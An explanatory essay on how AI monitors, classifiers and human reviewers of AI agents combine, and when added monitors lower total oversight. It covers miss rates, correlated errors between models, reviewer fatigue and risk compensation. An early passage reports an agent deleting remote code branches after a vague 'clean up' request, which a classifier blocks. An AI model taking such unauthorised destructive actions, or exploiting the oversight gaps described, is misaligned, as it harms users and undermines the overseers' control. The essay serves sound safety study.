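# When adding AI monitors to AI agents reduces total oversight

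## Monitors, human reviewers and what total oversight means

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. An agent can take far more actions than its user will read, so the companies that run agents have other AI systems check those actions. A classifier labels each action as allowed or blocked, usually before it runs. A monitor reads an agent's actions or its written reasoning and scores how suspicious or dangerous they are. A critic points out faults in another system's output for a human judge to consider. These systems, the human reviewers and the rules that connect them make up a monitoring stack.

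Each added monitor catches some harmful actions, but it may also lead human reviewers to look less carefully, either because they trust it or because it sends them too many messages. We have to measure whether monitors and reviewers together catch more than reviewers did alone, and that requires separate terms for what the reviewers catch and what the whole system catches.

### One action on its way through a stack

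*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a shared body of code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, while remote branches are on a server where colleagues may be using them. The agent lists the remote branches, picks out those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

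The system first checks the command against fixed rules. These immediately allow file reads and text searches, which change nothing, and edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can undo later. A delete command aimed at a server fits neither rule, so it goes to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, which might contain persuasive excuses. The classifier is instructed to check whether the user authorised this particular action, not just whether the action relates to the request. It blocks the command because "clean up" was vague, the deletion is destructive, and the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent then receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

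No person is involved until there have been three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. The software then stops the agent and passes the decision to the user. Passing a decision to a person, or to a more senior person, is called an escalation.

If the classifier lets the command through, the deletion can only be caught after the fact. OpenAI runs a monitor that works this way on its own coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that it reviews sessions after they end, examines both the agent's tool use and the model's internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people.

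An alert is a message telling a person that an action needs attention, and ordinary security software can raise alerts too. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what happens when security software on an employee's computer reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, has done something unusual. The alert doesn't explain why Codex did it. An AI triage agent then reviews logs of the original request, the commands and their results, the approvals and any blocked network connections. It sends an analysis to the security team, who judge whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something that needs escalation. The human reviewers are therefore reading one AI system's account of an alert about another.

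In the case of the deleted branches, the reviewer might end the session, withdraw the agent's access to the server and restore the branches from a copy, if there is one. These steps require authority as well as attention, and a reviewer without that authority can approve actions but cannot really intervene. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, lists the power to stop an agent, revoke its tools or roll back its actions as a separate safeguard.

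Very few actions reach a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report counts from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. The agent normally works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and must ask before acting outside it. Auto-review sends that request to a separate AI agent instead of the user. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Instead, they went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

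These counts measure workload but do not show how many of the 9,993 actions that ran were harmful, so they are not enough to tell whether three questions protect the user better or worse than 720 did.

### Where people stand

A person can approve each action, read the alerts, or audit samples of past actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the field's usual names for roughly these positions: in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. It defines "over the loop" as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance.

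Someone who approves each action sees it before it does any harm. But this demands a lot of attention, with 720 decisions in OpenAI's snapshot, and the approver is often the same programmer who wants the task finished. Someone who reads alerts has less to review but sees only what the monitor flags, and if the monitor can't tell bad actions from merely unusual ones, the alerts are mostly false alarms. An auditor who draws a random sample can see actions that nobody flagged and take time over them, though usually too late to stop them. The audit reduces later harm if it exposes a gap and someone repairs the classifier. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, which halts or overrides single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, which often uses data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm.

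Audits take staff time, so auditors have to choose which actions to read. One way to choose is trusted monitoring. A less capable AI model, which its developers have better grounds to trust, scores the actions of a more capable one, and people audit the highest-scoring actions within a fixed budget. If the staff can read 50 actions a week, they read that week's top 50. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the economic reason for arrangements of this general kind: expert human judgement is too expensive to spend on every action, while cheaper AI systems can check them all and pass on the suspicious cases.

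### Counting what a stack catches

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer searches for signs of trouble in a mostly harmless stream of actions. An overseer can make two kinds of error, so two numbers are needed to describe their performance. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that a monitor or person catches. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that they flag.

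Reducing false alarms can increase misses, as the classifier in Claude Code illustrates. Anthropic found that its quick first pass, tuned to lean towards blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 6.6 percent of a set of real dangerous actions. A slower second pass, which rechecked only the flagged actions, cut the false alarm rate to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent. The dangerous set held only 52 actions, so the 17 percent figure is rough.

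Both rates describe a single checker. Human scrutiny is the share of harmful actions that people themselves would notice, given what they look at and how carefully. Total oversight is the probability that any person or machine in the stack notices a harmful action and stops it in time.

Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. At first, human reviewers check the actions without a monitor. Then their employer adds an AI monitor, and the reviewers start to skim. Assume for now that whenever a reviewer or the monitor detects a harmful action, it is stopped in time.

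| Who is checking | Harmful actions noticed (of 100) | Harmless actions flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| People, before the monitor | 40 | 50 |
| The monitor | 70 | 99 |
| People, after the monitor | 20 | 25 |
| People and monitor together | 76 | 124 |

The monitor has a detection rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent. More than half of its 169 alerts are still false, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. Human scrutiny fell from 40 percent to 20 percent after the monitor was added. People now notice 20 of the 100 harmful actions, but the monitor also catches 14 of those, so people add only six to the monitor's 70. Total oversight is therefore 76 percent, not the 90 percent you would get by adding the two rates.

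Whether alerts arrive in time can change total oversight a good deal. If ten of the monitor's alerts reach a reviewer only after the data has gone, and nobody had spotted those ten actions independently, total oversight is 66 percent, although the monitor's detection rate has not changed.

Human scrutiny is also harder to measure than it looks in the table. When a classifier blocks an action before anyone sees it, the logs contain no evidence of whether a person would have noticed it. To find out, someone has to show reviewers harmless imitations of dangerous actions, without the classifier flagging or blocking them, and count how many the reviewers catch.

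### Three claims that come apart

People who worry about adding AI monitors may mean that it reduces human scrutiny, that it reduces total oversight, or that it increases expected damage. Expected damage is the harm that gets through, weighted by its likelihood and severity.

In the hypothetical stream, human scrutiny halves but total oversight nearly doubles, from 40 percent to 76 percent. A study that finds reviewers skimming therefore shows that human scrutiny falls, but not that total oversight does.

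With a weaker monitor, the same halving of human detections does reduce total oversight. If the monitor catches 15 of the 100 harmful actions, three of which people also catch, together they stop 32, eight fewer than people stopped alone. People perform the same in both cases, but the weaker monitor catches fewer of the actions they miss.

Total oversight is also an imperfect guide to expected damage. Suppose the employer, reassured that the stack stops 76 percent of harmful actions, gives the agents more work and wider access, and harmful actions rise from 100 to 400. If the stack still stops 76 percent, 96 get through, up from 60. Severity matters too, since a stack that stops every misplaced file but misses one deleted customer database may have an excellent detection rate. Damage can also fall while oversight gets worse, if a new model attempts fewer harmful actions.

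Of the three, expected damage is what people ultimately care about, and Gaube and colleagues accordingly judge oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. It is also the hardest to observe, because the worst harms are rare. Most research measures something easier to observe and leaves readers to infer the effect on expected damage.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Agents now produce more than people can read. For code, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wrote that the volume "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight". Their team at OpenAI built an automated reviewer that comments on proposed changes before programmers merge them. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. The team called over-reliance a serious risk, since programmers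 might take a clean review as a guarantee of safety. It also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, though it published no figure. This observation is compatible with the warning, because damage can fall even if people scrutinize the code less.

Reid and colleagues call it oversight saturation when the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention. They write that scrutiny is then "hollowed out", as people over-trust the system or approve requests by reflex, and that this can happen long before any particular failure gets past them. Their argument rests on older research into automation, and it establishes more about the effect on reviewers than about the effect on total oversight.

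Meanwhile, automated review has gone from optional to the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans would start with the classifier instead of approval prompts from August 14. Users had been approving 97 percent of those prompts. On October 22, the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

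Whether such a switch raises or lowers total oversight depends on how closely the person was checking actions before. When Anthropic introduced the classifier, which had a 17 percent miss rate, it called the change a substantial improvement for users who had turned the prompts off and "arguably a regression" for users who had been carefully checking every action.

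## The arithmetic of adding a layer

A little algebra shows how far people's attention has to slip before an added monitor reduces total oversight. Let h0 be the share of harmful actions that people catch on their own. Now give them a monitor that sends alerts but cannot block anything. It flags a share m of the harmful actions. People catch a share hf of the flagged ones and a share hu of the unflagged ones, and they stop in time whatever they catch. Total oversight becomes

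m·hf + (1 − m)·hu

which is lower than h0 whenever

hu < (h0 − m·hf) / (1 − m).

Suppose that people alone catch 50 percent of harmful actions, that the monitor flags 40 percent, and that people act on 90 percent of those flags. If people still catch half of the harmful actions the monitor misses, the total caught rises to 66 percent. If they have nearly stopped reading unflagged actions and catch only 5 percent of the harmful ones, the total falls to 39 percent, which is worse than having no monitor. The monitor makes no difference to the total when people catch about 23 percent of the harmful actions it misses. In this example, the monitor therefore still helps slightly if the reviewers' catch rate for unflagged actions falls by half, to 25 percent.

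That margin depends on the monitor finding things that people would have missed. The 66 percent figure assumes that people are equally good at spotting the actions the monitor flags and the ones it doesn't, but people and the monitor probably both find blatant cases easy. Suppose people alone catch 80 percent of the actions the monitor would flag and 30 percent of the rest, which still averages 50 percent. The monitor then adds only four points, even if people review as carefully as before. If hu, the share of unflagged actions that people catch, falls from 30 percent to 23 percent, the whole gain disappears.

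Real judgements show the same trade-off. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including AI agents' plans that might be unsafe and model answers that might be deceptive. Some raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. On the 65 percent of items that Sonnet alone got right, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with this help. On the 35 percent it got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7 percent without help and 20.6 percent with it. Weighted by their shares, that is a gain of 4.8 points and a loss of 5.6, and overall accuracy fell from 62.5 to 61.7 percent. With a different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, the loss was about as large but the gain was larger, and overall accuracy was two points higher than without help.

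Shi and colleagues compare conditions and don't claim to prove that the help caused the change. Most of the items aren't harmful actions. But for detailed plans that were unsafe, human accuracy is a detection rate in the strict sense, and it was lower with help: 81.2 or 84.9 percent, depending on the method, compared with 89.7 percent without it.

A classifier that blocks actions by itself is safer in this respect, because nobody has to confirm its flags. In the formula, hf becomes 1 and total oversight becomes m + (1 − m)·hu, which is never less than m. If m is at least as large as h0, adding the classifier cannot reduce average oversight, even if people stop checking. Claude Code's classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous actions, so only a user who had been catching more than 83 percent of them could end up with less oversight by switching from approval prompts.

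### When the average hides a loss

That guarantee applies to the average harmful action, but some harmful actions do far more damage than others. Suppose that 90 percent of them are ordinary and the classifier catches 95 percent of these. The other 10 percent are of rare kinds that do 100 times as much damage, and the classifier catches none of them. Suppose also that people caught half of all harmful actions before the classifier was added, but now feel reassured by it and catch only 5 percent of those it misses.

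| Per 1,000 harmful actions | People alone | Classifier and relaxed people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms missed (of 900) | 450 | 43 |
| Rare harms missed (of 100) | 50 | 95 |
| Share of all harms caught | 50% | 86% |
| Damage (one ordinary harm = 1) | 5,450 | 9,543 |

Detection rises from 50 to 86 percent, but expected damage rises by 75 percent. At these detection rates, expected damage rises whenever a rare harm is more than about nine times as damaging as an ordinary one, not only when it is 100 times as damaging. At a factor of 100, people would have to keep catching at least 46 percent of what reaches them, almost as much as before, to prevent an increase.

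The assumption that the classifier misses every rare harm is extreme, but it plausibly misses rare harms more often than common ones, since developers tune classifiers on the kinds of harm they have already seen. If so, people are still needed to catch the harms the classifier can't recognise, but nothing flags those harms for review. One response is to keep people reading some unflagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this choice for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, and people reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of those errors but people also continued ordinary review, 25 did. However, the simulation held the reviewers' success rate fixed, so it leaves out any decline in their attention as the AI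 improves.

### Layers that miss the same things

Another response to a monitor's blind spots is to add a second monitor. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains the reasoning, which is known as defence in depth. If each of several safeguards is meant to be sufficient alone, it can be far less likely that all of them fail than that one does. But this works only to the extent that they fail on different occasions.

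If two layers miss shares q1 and q2 of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, both miss a share q1q2. If the misses have a correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide, the joint miss rate is

q1q2 + ρ√(q1(1−q1)q2(1−q2)).

Two layers that each miss 20 percent of harmful actions will together miss 4 percent if their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 12 percent if ρ = 0.5. The same correlation increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. If each layer misses only 1 percent, together they will miss one harmful action in 10,000 at ρ = 0 and about 50 in 10,000 at ρ = 0.5.

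Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

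Language models also share training data and methods. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much pairs of models agree beyond chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible excess, so independent models score 0. Across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

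Similarity also affected how models judged each other. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. A monitor built from a model similar to the agent's could be lenient in the same way.

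*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with capability in a larger collection of models. When two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. On another leaderboard, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. These figures measure how often two wrong answers match, but a monitoring stack depends on how often two monitors are wrong at once.

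Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, later measured this directly by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with average error correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k−1)ρ) independent ones, so these nine were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. If any one monitor can raise the alarm, the share of items that all nine got wrong is more relevant, and it was 5.1 percent. Each model was wrong on about a third of items, so adding the other eight did help. But if their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 1,000 items tested, rather than 51.

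In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as they would if they were independent. The joint-miss formula gives nearly the same ratio. The errors of leading models and small models whose weights anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07.

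A less accurate model can therefore be the better second monitor. Suppose these error rates were miss rates. Two leading models that each miss 8 percent, with a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, would jointly miss 4.8 percent. Replacing one of them with a small model that misses 34 percent, with a correlation of 0.07, would lower the joint miss rate to 3.6 percent. This is a point in favour of trusted monitoring, where a weaker model checks a stronger one. However, a model that is wrong a third of the time would also flag a great many harmless actions.

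Detectors of AI-written text do a job closer to a monitor's. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found a correlation of 0.27 between the misses of detectors from different developers, and 0.43 between those of two detectors from the same developer on the same test set. One of the two same-developer detectors missed 36 percent of the texts the other missed, but only 4 percent of the texts the other caught.

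Models share fewer mistakes with people than with each other. In Shi and colleagues' tasks, human errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. The gap was wider for telling real images from synthetic ones: *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Few of these tasks involve agents' actions, so the figures are only proxies for the correlations in a real monitoring stack. In all three studies, though, the correlations were highest between models. This makes a loss of human attention worse than it looks, because the reviewer who stops reading is the layer whose misses overlap least with the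 others'.

People can also lose this independence without becoming careless, if they see the machine's answer before forming their own. A model can lose it too, if it sees the person's answer first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial of medical diagnosis. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3 percent when it answered first.

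### Sagan's guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra layers of protection can do harm. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts had urged Congress to put more guards on American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure through common-cause failure, shirking or overcompensation.

In a common-cause failure, one fault disables every layer at once. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* gives a version of Sagan's aircraft example in which each extra engine makes it less likely that the plane is left with no working engine, but more likely that one engine catches fire and brings the plane down. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because each new recruit might be working for the attackers. A monitor with access to an agent's logs and a company's servers likewise gives attackers one more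 system to subvert.

Shirking, or social loafing, is when people do less because they expect others to do the job. Psychologists have documented it since the 1960s. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) noted that more than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft before it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the cause, but that is a guess, since 100 diligent people would also miss a fault that is hard to see.

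Overcompensation means taking more risks because the system now seems safer. It is the same thing as risk compensation.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a numerical example, which Bunn (2004) described and challenged in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's example, one guard working alone is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards it falls to zero. Instead of subtracting points, Bunn assumed that each added guard leaves the others 85 percent as effective as before. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, treating the guards as independent.

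| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Security collapses because the model uses subtraction. With multiplication, it peaks at four or five guards and then declines slowly, or climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there if each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5 percent. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe the guards are useless.

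Extra guards might even make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants had said that they would probably run from attackers who outgunned them. With enough colleagues, they might stand and fight. Similarly, a monitor that picks out 50 actions could make careful reading seem worthwhile again to a reviewer who faces 10,000 and has given up reading them properly. Bunn concluded that "from first principles alone, we have no basis for judging" where real guard forces stood on the curve, and he wanted data from mock attacks.

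Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, worked out when shirking outweighs the benefit of having more checkers. In the model, each checker is penalized if an error gets past the whole team, but checking takes effort. Each added checker makes the others' effort matter less, so individual miss rates always rise. Whether the team's miss rate also rises depends on how steeply the effort needed for each further improvement increases as a checker's own miss rate falls. If it increases steeply (an elasticity of marginal cost above 1), checkers relax only a little and the larger team is more reliable. Below 1, they relax so much that the larger team is less reliable, and at exactly 1 the team's reliability stays the same. The same algebra applies to one person working beside a machine with a fixed miss rate, provided that the person is penalized for failures and knows how good the machine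 is. A better monitor can then reduce total oversight even though the person is behaving sensibly.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force with all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Only common-cause failure, in the form of infiltrators, reduced security by itself. Shirking wasted money and made the infiltration problem worse. This is weaker evidence than it seems that shirking can't reduce security by itself, because in the model a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 percent, so a large enough force always makes up the loss.

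Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies. Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Carroll held that redundancy's most important effect is making people feel safe.

### Risk compensation

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers, feeling safer in safer cars, drove more dangerously and largely cancelled out the benefit. For AI agents, the equivalent of driving more dangerously is giving them more work, wider access or fewer restrictions.

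Missed harms increase whenever activity grows by a larger factor than the miss rate shrinks, as happened with the reassured employer in the earlier example. If detection rises from 50 to 80 percent, the miss rate shrinks by a factor of 2.5, so a company that triples what its agents do ends up with 20 percent more missed harms. Each action is still much safer than before, and the company may reasonably think the extra work is worth the extra damage, at least if it pays for the damage itself.

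The economist Philip Trammell has modelled how an AI lab might make this choice. The lab chooses C, which represents how capable its system is or how widely the lab deploys it. Given an amount S of safety work, the system avoids catastrophe with probability e^(−C/S). The lab gets C + k if the system avoids catastrophe and nothing otherwise, where k is the value of carrying on without the system. One more unit of C raises the lab's payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a proportion 1/S. The lab stops raising C when the two proportions are equal, at C = S − k.

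If k = 1 and S = 1, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. If S rises to 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the probability of survival falls to 61 percent. If S rises to 4, it chooses C = 3 and the probability falls to 47 percent. The added safety work makes catastrophe more likely because it leads a cautious lab to deploy.

This result depends on C having no upper limit. If the lab has no use for a C above 3, further safety work stops raising C once it reaches that level, and survival is back up to 78 percent by S = 12. Aviation probably followed such a curve. Few people died in the first aeroplanes because hardly anyone would fly in them. Once flying was common, further safety improvements mostly just saved lives.

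Compensation is therefore strongest where fear of accidents is holding people back. If a company keeps its agents off its live servers because it can't watch them, a good monitor may lead it to let them on. Compensation is weaker for a programmer who has already switched off every approval prompt, because they have few precautions left to drop.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" between these situations, where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for the deployment to benefit society. The developer collects most of the gains while other people bear part of the risk. The paper also warns of a false sense of security, in which people skip precautions because they overestimate a system's safety. The two problems can occur together, but only the false sense of security would go away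 if everyone knew the true risks.

The evidence on how much people compensate is mixed. Many later studies of road safety, including some that followed up Peltzman's, found little or no effect. Studies of NASCAR racing found a strong effect, which fits Trammell's model, because a racing driver always has a use for more speed. On ordinary roads, drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer, which could hide some of the effect. Still, compensation rarely seems to cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure, and we can't learn from the driving studies how much extra freedom companies will give to agents they believe are well watched.

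People respond to the safety they perceive. A manager who sees detection rise from 50 to 86 percent, as in the rare-harm example, has good reason to give the agents more work, even though expected damage has already risen by 75 percent.

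## How many alerts people can review

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent will flag 9 of the harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 is real. At two minutes per alert, a day's alerts take more than 330 hours to read, which is a full eight-hour day for over 40 people.

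*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. Because break-ins are so rare, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in how well such software performs. A false alarm rate of 1 percent seems low only if one ignores how rare real cases are, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

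The company can reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, the score above which it sends an alert, but the monitor will then miss more harmful actions. The table assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless actions follow bell curves of equal width, a common simplification.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Harmful actions flagged (of 10) | False alarms a day | Hours of reading a day |
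|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 9.9 | 100,000 | 3,334 |
| 1% | 90% | 9.0 | 10,000 | 334 |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7.0 | 1,000 | 34 |
| 0.01% | 46% | 4.6 | 100 | 3.5 |

Raising the false alarm rate from 0.1 percent to 1 percent catches two more harmful actions and adds 9,000 false alarms a day, so each additional harmful action found takes about 150 hours of reading. Raising the rate from 1 percent to 10 percent would require more than 3,300 hours for each additional one.

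In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) work out that an agent should escalate a decision to a person when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75 percent sure. By the same reasoning, the company should accept the 1 percent false alarm rate if catching one more harmful action is worth 150 hours of reading, as it easily could be.

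This rule assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the thousandth question takes no more effort than the first. If people tire, extra alerts take time to read and also make people worse at judging the alerts they would have received anyway. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had already objected to setting an alarm's threshold without considering its operator. They modelled the machine and its operator as two noisy observers whose errors partly overlap. The threshold that best balanced detections and false alarms for the machine alone was not the best one for the pair, and they advised designers to take the operator's workload into account.

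### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of fatigue on the review of coding agents. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Many were deliberately hard to judge, such as harmless commands that look alarming and dangerous commands in disguise. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the others went to a person. Each outcome had a cost:

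| Correct label | Cost of letting the action run | Cost of escalating it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, escalating almost everything gave the lowest total. This result follows largely from the numbers chosen. Letting through one action that should be blocked adds 49 to the total, while escalating all 42 safe actions adds only 42. Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would give a different result. The table also has no penalty for reviewers' mistakes, so every escalation counts as a complete fix.

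The next step was to let the reviewer tire. After ℓ escalations, the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes up to the 25th escalation. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each escalation, reaching 60 percent at the 45th and 20 percent at the 65th, where it stays.

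A dangerous action, here meaning one that needs approval or should be blocked, can now get through because it scored below the threshold or because a tired reviewer approved it. With C = 25, escalating everything lets 57 percent of dangerous actions through, while the best policy escalates only 64 percent of actions and lets 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Compared with escalating everything, the best policy reduces the share that gets through from 69 to 56 percent with C = 10, and from 39 to 22 percent with C = 50.

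The peak follows from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan says. The curve isn't based on human data, and it unrealistically assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at first. The percentages also depend on the order of the queue. Under full escalation, 57 percent of the dangerous actions get through, but the formula gives about 51 percent if they are spread evenly through the queue. Two-thirds of the actions in the set are dangerous, compared with one in 100,000 in the earlier example, so the figures are of little use for predicting an ordinary day's work.

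Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky, using a language model to play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance reviewer. The three reached a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. That gap may come more from the assigned roles than from any disagreement that real reviewers would have.

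### What other models assume about people

Turan claims no new mechanism and credits research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to hand to a person. Most of that research assumes that the person's accuracy is fixed and their time is unlimited, so if one expert is better than everyone else at everything, the system will send that expert every case.

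*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on experts' time. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch, such as a day's work, without giving any expert more cases than they can take. In simulated fraud detection with nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent. Each simulated analyst has characteristic weaknesses but doesn't become less reliable over the day.

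In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), limited capacity delays reviews. Posts wait in a queue for human moderators, and the algorithm has to weigh the harm of a late review against the harm of no review.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, let the expert tire. In their system, FALCON, simulated experts first warm up and then decline along an S-shaped curve. After the peak, accuracy on a person's ρth case is

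b + (p − b) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m))),

where p is peak accuracy, b is the lowest level it falls to, m is the number of cases at which it falls fastest and k sets how sharp the fall is. One simulated expert starts at 80 percent, peaks at 95 and declines towards 50. Only cases that the person handles add to fatigue, and nobody recovers until the next session. FALCON learns to take the person's workload into account as well as the difficulty of the case, so it can give a hard case to a fresh expert and keep a similar one from a tired expert.

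On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that ignore fatigue. Sharing the work between person and machine did better than leaving it all to either one only when the simulated experts tired. So in both FALCON and Turan's simulation, an intermediate amount of human review works best because reviewers are assumed to tire.

### How real reviewers compare

Nobody appears to have fitted such a curve to people reviewing agents' actions. Turan lists this as future work. Zhang and colleagues checked their curve against a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls (calling a woman back for further tests) fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings.

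A much larger study, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found no such decline among 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers they caught did not change over 200 readings done without a break of 20 minutes or more. They also got faster and raised fewer false alarms, with the share of women they recalled falling from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. The paper also cites Norwegian data in which the number of cancers found fell, but only by about 5 percent over the first 100 cases.

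These readers were specialists who set their own pace and chose when to rest, and about one woman in 100 had cancer. Someone reading agent alerts, of which one in 1,100 is real, may well lose concentration sooner. Still, the result is evidence that not everyone's reliability drops sharply after a few dozen cases.

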